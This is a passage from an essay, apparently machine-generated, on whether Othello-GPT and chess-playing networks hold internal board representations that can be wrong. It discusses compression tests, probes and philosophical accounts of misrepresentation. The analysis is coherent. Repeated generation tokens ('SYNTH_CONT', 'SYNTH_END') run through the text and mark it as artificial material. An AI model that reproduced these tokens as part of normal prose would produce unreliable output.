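Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly all predicted turns were legal, and a probe found the right intersection in at least 91 per cent of cases. But networks trained on shortest routes scored only 0.05 to 0.10 on compression, and one trained on random routes scored 0.50. The random-route network scored 100 per cent on continuations of a single turn, so its inconsistencies appear only in longer continuations, as in the stacking game.

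The random-route network also did best on the distinction test and on detours, which fits the Othello results. Vafa and colleagues conclude that random data help a network recover more of the structure, but in both experiments the random training set was also the largest. One comparison partly separates the two factors. A network trained on 31 million near-shortest routes, which took simulated traffic into account, had a compression score no better than that of a much smaller network trained on 2.9 million shortest routes. A larger set of strategic data may therefore not be enough.

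### The probability threshold

Balogh and Jelasity call the cut-off ε ad hoc, and their own attacks avoid it by using only the network's top prediction. Vafa and colleagues tested how much the choice of cut-off matters, but only on the taxi networks. For the random-route network, compression precision rose from 0.16 at a cut-off of 10 per cent to 0.46 at 1 per cent, 0.79 at 0.01 per cent and 0.99 at 0.0001 per cent. But at the lowest cut-off its distinction recall fell to 0.11, because a network that accepts almost everything can't tell positions apart. No cut-off gave a good score on every measure, which supports their conclusion about the taxi networks.

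The exact threshold should hardly matter for the synthetic version of Othello-GPT, because 1 per cent falls in the wide gap between the probabilities the model assigns to legal moves and those it assigns to illegal ones.

The championship version has no such gap. It may give a bad legal move less than 1 per cent probability, which the test counts as rejecting the move. This lowers distinction recall, which requires the network to accept legal moves that strong players avoid. It also lowers precision, since the network may reject a move in a position where it is bad and accept it in another where it is good. The scores of 0.65 and 0.27 may therefore partly reflect strategy, though they don't show how much.

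Comparing all the probabilities after the two move lists avoids the cut-off. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (2024) defines two sequences as similar if, after every continuation, the network's probabilities for the next symbol are similar. But if "similar" means "within a small margin", one sequence can be similar to a second, and the second to a third, without the first being similar to the third. The sequences then don't fall into distinct groups, so there is no definite set of states to compare with the game's.

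### A good board with different predictions

A network can represent the board correctly and still predict different continuations for the same position if its predictions also depend on the moves that led there. Suppose two orders of moves reach the same position, and strong players continue with a certain move 2 per cent of the time after the first order and 0.5 per cent after the second, perhaps because the weaker of them prefer the first order. A perfect model of these games would give the move those same probabilities. If the threshold for accepting a move lay between them, the compression test would count an error.

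Karvonen's chess network estimated the players' skill from their moves. For such a network, reaching the same position by different moves changes the evidence about the players.

Under the strict scoring, a single case of this kind counts as a failure. If the network treated the two lists differently on one check in 200, its chance of passing all 1,500 checks would be about 0.05 per cent. A network could therefore treat the lists alike 99.5 per cent of the time and still get a compression score of 0.00. The championship version's score shows that its predictions depend on the move order at some point, but not that it treats the two lists as unrelated.

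The pairs of move lists also came from random games, which are unfamiliar to the championship version. Transpositions from championship games would make a fairer test. Strategy and unfamiliar openings would be weaker explanations if the network also failed on those transpositions by large differences in probability.

### Tests of what the network learns next

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* shares three of its four authors with the work on the compression and distinction tests. Its new method tests how a trained network generalises when it learns a new task. The researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network a little further on 100 labelled move lists, and recorded its labels for other lists. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If the network relies on the board, it should give the same label to lists that lead to the same board, and should often give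 different labels to lists that lead to different boards.

Two move lists that lead to the same Othello board always contain the same moves, because every move fills a square permanently. In a random sample, lists that contain the same moves also almost always lead to the same board, so a network could do well by comparing only which moves the lists contain. The researchers therefore chose one board that many ten-move openings reach and used all 210 legal orderings of its ten moves, along with their shorter beginnings. Some of these orderings lead to different boards, as the lists with E3 do.

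On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. Without training on moves, the same network scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training brought its legal top predictions to 99.9 per cent, but thus did not make it more likely to rely on the board. Four networks of other designs treated the same board more consistently after training, with scores rising from 0.23–0.47 to 0.56–0.68.

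The transformer was also worse at telling different boards apart when they had the same legal moves. It scored 0.46 on these boards, compared with 0.63 on boards with different legal moves. The other four networks showed the same gap. This fits the same paper's finding that networks often recover just enough of the board to work out the legal moves.

These scores are weaker evidence about whether the network represents the board. A network can represent the board accurately along with other information, such as the order of recent moves, and may use either when it learns arbitrary labels from 100 examples. The 210 openings also lead to very similar boards, and a network that stores the board square by square would tend to give similar boards similar labels, which lowers the second score.

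In the same paper, the researchers also trained the networks to identify which player had more discs on the board. The transformer that had already learned to predict moves was right in 95.6 per cent of cases, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that started from random weights. When the task was to identify which half of the board held more black discs, the figures were 96.5 and 85.5 per cent. Neither answer follows from the legal moves alone, so these results suggest that move prediction had taught the network something about the colours of discs.

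### Comparing internal states

Compression and distinction test only a network's predictions, so they can't show whether two different predictions come from two different internal boards. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) moves the comparison inside the network. If N₁ and N₂ are the sets of neurons that fire after two inputs, the overlap is

|N₁ ∩ N₂| ÷ |N₁ ∪ N₂|,

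the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap should be high when two inputs lead to the same state and low when they lead to different ones. The paper reports that transformers pass this test on state-tracking problems. Those transformers write out intermediate steps, though, which Othello-GPT can't do.

For Othello-GPT, researchers could use the existing probes to make a more direct comparison, by taking the pairs from the compression test and decoding the board after each move list. If the two decoded boards differ in the pairs that fail, the network represents the position wrongly after at least one of the lists, as the misrepresentation reading predicts. If the boards agree but the predictions still differ, the cause lies in how the network uses the board or in other information it carries. The championship version would supply plenty of failing pairs,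 but its probe errors would make the results harder to interpret than those for the synthetic version, which fails only 2 per cent of the time.

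## What standard makes an internal board state wrong

A probe can show that the board decoded from a network differs from the true board. The network's state is wrong only if it is supposed to match the true board, and error rates can't show whether it is. The misrepresentation reading assumes that the state is supposed to match. On the training-games reading, the state only has to help predict how the training games continue.

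Philosophers have long disputed what makes a mental state false, and some now apply their theories to language models. Three cases, which all assume that the probe reads the network correctly, show where the theories differ:

- In an unedited random game, the synthetic version of Othello-GPT has D3 as white when the disc is black.
- The network has D3 right as black, and a researcher edits the activations so that D3 becomes white.
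- A chess network trained on Lichess games makes an illegal move after 60 random opening moves, and its internal board has a wrong square that would make the move legal.

Most of the illegal moves that Balogh and Jelasity checked were also illegal on the decoded board, so the third case is the less common kind.

### Why correlation is not enough

On the simplest theory, a state stands for whatever it reliably occurs with, so no state can be false. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on an online forum, gives the example of an activation that occurs when a network receives a picture of a horse, and sometimes when it receives a picture of a cow at night. On this theory, the activation stands for "horse, or cow at night", which is correct both times. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. In Othello, the activations for a white disc on D3 would stand for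 "D3 is white, or this is one of the positions in which the network treats a black disc there as white".

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes a strict theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske. A state carries the information that D3 is white only if, under suitable background conditions, D3 is certain to be white whenever the state occurs. A false state therefore does not carry that information, and neither does a state that is right 99.6 per cent of the time. Dretske judged a state by the information it carried at the end of learning, but even the fully trained Othello network makes errors in games like those it trained on. Other theorists require only that the state raise the probability that D3 is white.

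Researchers who train a probe on the true board are using the true board as the standard, which may hide some of the network's errors. For example, the neuron that responds to A4 sometimes pushes the network's representation of B4 towards the wrong owner. If other activations indicate when this happens, a probe trained on the true contents of B4 can learn to correct for this. The decoded board would then be more accurate than the board the network uses, although a linear probe can make only limited corrections of this kind.

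### Information that the network uses

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adds two conditions to information. She considers a system that performs a task, which she defines as a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. A pattern of activations represents a property of the inputs if it meets three criteria:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
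- Use: the system uses this information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for a given input.

She measures information as

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where Z is the property (here, what is on D3), h stands for the activations, H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations. A probe's expected loss is never below H(Z | h), so a successful probe guarantees that the activations carry information.

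Harding's first criterion, that the activations carry information about the property, is almost too easy to meet in Othello, because any activations that preserve the move list determine the board, even in an untrained network. She limits this problem by allowing only probes that plausibly decode the information the way the rest of the network does, which favours small, linear probes. Her second criterion is that the network uses the information. To test this, researchers remove the information about the property from the activations, leave them otherwise unchanged, and check whether the output gets worse.

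Harding counts a state as incorrect if later layers handle it in the usual way and so process the input as though it had a property it lacks. This usually makes the output worse, but not always. The D3 error that arises without editing is therefore a misrepresentation even when D3 affects no legal move, provided that later layers treat the disc as white. The edited D3 state is also a misrepresentation, as long as later layers don't restore the true colour.

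Harding's verdict on the random opening depends on the task, which she stipulates rather than deriving it from the network's history. If the inputs are Lichess games, a game that begins with 60 random moves falls outside the task and the criteria don't apply. If the inputs are all legal games and a good output is a legal move, the wrong square is a misrepresentation. She also notes that theorists disagree about whether errors caused by a shift in the inputs, with no fault in the system, are misrepresentations. Supporters of Karen Neander's approach, for instance, usually deny that they are.

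*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that criteria tied to a task make findings less general. Under such criteria, one could say only that Othello-GPT represents the board for the task of predicting random games, and would have to test again for other tasks. The paper also rejects the third criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls that criterion redundant for its own purposes. Both objections concern which states count as representations, and neither implies that a representation can't be false.

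### Structure that the network exploits

Other theories start from a resemblance between two structures, such as a map and a town. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) builds on Nicholas Shea's version. Paweł Gładziejewski defends a related theory, on which a representation must both guide action and correspond to what it represents. A standard example is the rat brain, which has cells that are each most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so relations among the cells mirror relations among the places.

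Resemblances of this kind are easy to find, so Williams requires the system to exploit them. Its processing must be sensitive to the internal relations. If the hues of a person's neurons happened to mirror some pattern in the world, they would still represent nothing, because no brain process responds to hue. The resemblance must also help explain the system's success. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in a far galaxy, but that match would not help explain anything the frog does well.

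The Othello edits show that the network's predictions depend on its states for single squares, but not that they depend on relations between those states. The probe's directions are arranged like the board, but Beckmann and Queloz did not test whether the network relies on this arrangement. The neurons that pick out legal moves are better evidence that the network uses relations, since they respond to combinations of squares.

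Resemblance comes in degrees, so a naturally wrong D3 makes the internal board a slightly worse map, and the edit does the same deliberately. Williams proposes using such edits to find out which resemblance a network exploits, by increasing its match with each of two rival structures and comparing how much the output improves. For a language model that names capital cities, one structure is the real pairs of countries and capitals, and the other is the words that most often occur together, such as "Australia" and "Sydney".

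Williams describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues moved a language model's activations towards or away from a city's true coordinates. Moving them away made the model much worse at naming the country, while moving them closer helped only a little, perhaps because the model was already near its best. Williams objects that they scored the answers against real geography, although the model had learned only to predict text, and that they tested no rival structure. A similar experiment on Othello-GPT would correct squares that the network gets wrong without any intervention, then measure whether it gives more probability to the moves played in the games.

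After a random chess opening, the network's internal board state could represent either the actual position or the positions that usually follow similar moves in Lichess games. A square that differs from the actual board is an error if the network succeeds by matching that board, but it may be accurate if the network succeeds by matching the usual positions.

### What a state depicts and what it is used for

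In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), Robert Cummins distinguishes what a representation depicts from its target, which is what the system uses it to depict on a particular occasion. If a visitor follows a good map of Amsterdam in Rotterdam, the map is still accurate, and the error is in using it there.

The internal board with a white D3 accurately depicts a position with a white disc on D3. It is wrong because the network applies it to a game in which that disc is black. An edited board is wrong for the same reason, whoever produced it. The distinction between the position a board depicts and the game it is applied to also fits the edits by Li and colleagues that created boards no legal game can reach. Such a board depicts a definite position but could never be accurate about a legal game.

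Whether the chess network's board state is wrong depends on the state's target. A square that differs from the actual board is an error if the network uses the state as the current position, but it may be correct if the network uses the state as a typical position in games with similar moves. Cummins's distinction doesn't determine which way the network uses the state.

### The function that training selected

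Teleosemantic theories derive the standard from a system's history. In the forum dialogue's example, the heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped its owners' ancestors survive, so a heart that stops fails to perform its function. The thumping noise did not help them survive, so it is only a by-product. On these theories, a state is false when it malfunctions in a similar way.

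Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training selects a network's weights much as evolution selects traits, because it keeps the weights that reduce prediction errors. Training makes directed changes rather than random ones, but the two see no reason for this to matter, since both processes create a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. Beckmann and Queloz report a similar argument by Mollo and Millière. If training gave a state the function of representing one thing, activating that state for something else is an error.

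If training shaped the network's D3 state because it tracks the disc's colour, which improves the predictions, then the state's function is to track that colour. When the network gets D3 wrong without intervention, it has malfunctioned. A D3 state that a researcher has edited to the wrong colour is also false, because it keeps its function, but the network hasn't malfunctioned, because the error came from outside. If the board state is instead a side effect of rules that training selected for other reasons, as some supporters of the local-rules reading hold, then it has no function, like the thumping of the heart, and can't be false.

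Frogs and toads illustrate why these theories differ on the random opening. They snap at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. On Neander's theory, the toad's perceptual state represents something small, dark and moving, so the state is correct even if the thing is a pellet. On Shea's theory, a frog that snaps at a pellet has failed, because catching flies or food is what kept the habit in place.

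In Lichess games, the cues a network uses to infer the board nearly always indicate the true position, but after 60 random moves they may not. On Neander's approach, the network's state may then correctly register the familiar cues. On Shea's approach, the state is wrong if training kept it because it matched the true position during training.

### Where the verdicts differ

The table assumes that the network uses the board, which is best supported for the synthetic version of Othello-GPT.

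| Account | Naturally wrong square, Othello | Edited square, Othello | Wrong square after a random opening, chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and use (Harding) | Wrong | Wrong | Depends on the stipulated task |
| Exploited structure (Williams, after Shea) | Less accurate | Less accurate | Less accurate if the network succeeds by matching the position |
| Content and target (Cummins) | Wrong | Wrong | Depends on the target |
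| Selected function (Neander) | Wrong | Wrong, without a malfunction | Probably not wrong |
| Selected function (Shea) | Wrong | Wrong, without a malfunction | Wrong if matching the position is why training kept the state |

D3 is wrong under every account in both Othello cases, so reading them as misrepresentation doesn't depend on which account is chosen. The accounts agree because, in synthetic games, the true position is also what best supports prediction, though the two can differ in curated games.

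A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* rejects selected functions as the standard and proposes that a state is mistaken if and only if it leads to bad predictions. A white D3 would be mistaken when it makes the network predict an illegal E3, but not when it changes no prediction. Most of the wrong boards that accompany legal moves late in a game would no longer count as errors. The wrong square in the chess case still would, because it leads to an illegal move. This standard avoids questions about a network's history, but it treats a harmless false board the same as a true one.

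### The board or the next move as the target

The main argument against treating the board as the standard is that training checks only the predicted next move. Williams accepts that any language model trained only to predict text has this kind of task. He imagines that Poland's capital moves from Warsaw to Kraków while most people go on writing "Warsaw". A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong about the capital but successful at its task. One speaker in the forum dialogue similarly says that a model that produces false statements such as "the earth is flat" may, by its own standard, be predicting well. By the same argument, an internal state that is wrong about D3 is not a failure as long as the predicted moves fit the games.

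Williams thinks further training on human ratings can change a model's task, because raters reward answers for being accurate. Othello-GPT and the chess networks had no such training, so the objection applies to them in full.

Representing the board accurately can be a means to predicting moves. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. Williams agrees that this is possible. A model that imitates a person with poor geography might start from the real capitals and then adjust its answer away from the truth. The whole model's task would be prediction, but one of its steps would have the function of matching the world. Similarly, the heart's function is to pump blood, even though evolution favours it only for its effect on survival and reproduction.

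This reply shows that the board can be the target, but whether it is depends on the mechanism. The evidence that it is the target is good for the synthetic version of Othello-GPT. The model's predictions follow edits to its internal board, and its activations distinguish the colours of discs that don't affect the current legal moves, which a state that targeted only the next move would not need. The evidence is weaker for the chess networks, because wrong boards seem to explain few of their illegal moves.

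Beckmann and Queloz add that a network learns to distinguish two situations only if the distinction improves its predictions. So even if its internal states are about the board, training makes them only as accurate as is useful for prediction. A network trained on championship games may track a square poorly because strong players' choices rarely depend on it. If the network's state is about the board, it is still wrong when it misrepresents that square, even though correcting the error would barely improve the network's predictions.

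### Conclusions about Othello-GPT

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that Othello-GPT has a form of understanding of a changing state of the world. They borrow an analogy from Li. A crow outside a window listens to two people calling out Othello moves and begins to call out legal ones. The players find seeds on its perch that show the current board, and when they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only on the new arrangement. The analogy supports the view that the seeds are about the game, since the crow bases its calls on them. If the crow itself misplaced a seed, it would be natural to say that it had the board wrong.

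They also take the championship version's saliency maps, in which many squares affect each prediction, as a sign that the network understands the board as a connected system. This is the weakest part of their case because the probe behind the maps is often wrong. They warn against generalising from Othello, a small closed game with no hidden information, to the wider world.

Goldstein and Levinstein similarly conclude that such networks represent the game and don't merely predict the next word. But they doubt that a model of Othello is enough for a world model in the fuller sense, which includes causes and physical processes, because the rules of Othello are like a grammar that allows some moves and forbids others. Their doubt is about how rich the representation is, and a state that represents only a disc's colour can still be false.

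*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that most probes look for a concept such as "cat", which is neither true nor false by itself, while a probe for "Black tile on e4" looks for a complete proposition, which can be false. Success with such a probe tends to suggest that part of the network represents the proposition, but the paper notes the objection that correlations are easy to find, and discusses altering the activations as a further method.

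### How much error a board state can hold

No definite limit follows from any of these accounts. Harding asks for a probe whose average loss is below "some threshold", which she leaves open. An estimate from the error rates shows how little the information criterion excludes. By a standard result in information theory, Fano's inequality, a probe with an error rate e on three possible contents leaves at most

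−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) + e

bits of uncertainty. For the linear probe on the synthetic version, which gets 0.4 per cent of squares wrong, this is about 0.04 bits per square. For the nonlinear probe on the championship version, with 9.4 per cent wrong, it is about 0.54 bits. A square with three equally likely contents has 1.58 bits. The championship version's activations therefore still remove much of the uncertainty about the board, despite the many wrong squares.

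On the structural account, a state's accuracy is a matter of degree. Williams quotes Lee and Calder's condition that success must depend on how closely the internal structure resembles its object. A board with many errors can meet this condition if each further error makes predictions worse and each correction makes them better. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* similarly treats a decline in a model's behaviour as its beliefs become less accurate as evidence that the model uses those beliefs. It also requires beliefs to be coherent, which would count against a network whose rules give conflicting colours for the same disc, however few squares the probe gets wrong.

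Function-based accounts allow the most error. They require a state to have been right often enough in training for its accuracy to explain why training kept it, which could be far less than always. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a similar tolerance in a language model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which is strongest only when the text is about that bridge but can be weakly active for similar ones. A D3 state that is sometimes weakly active for the wrong colour would be acceptable by the same standard.

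By these standards, the synthetic version of Othello-GPT is well within any reasonable limit on error. The championship version carries plenty of information about the board, but edits to its internal board had poor results, so it has not been shown to meet the criterion of use. That, more than its error rate, is why its status as a representation is in doubt.
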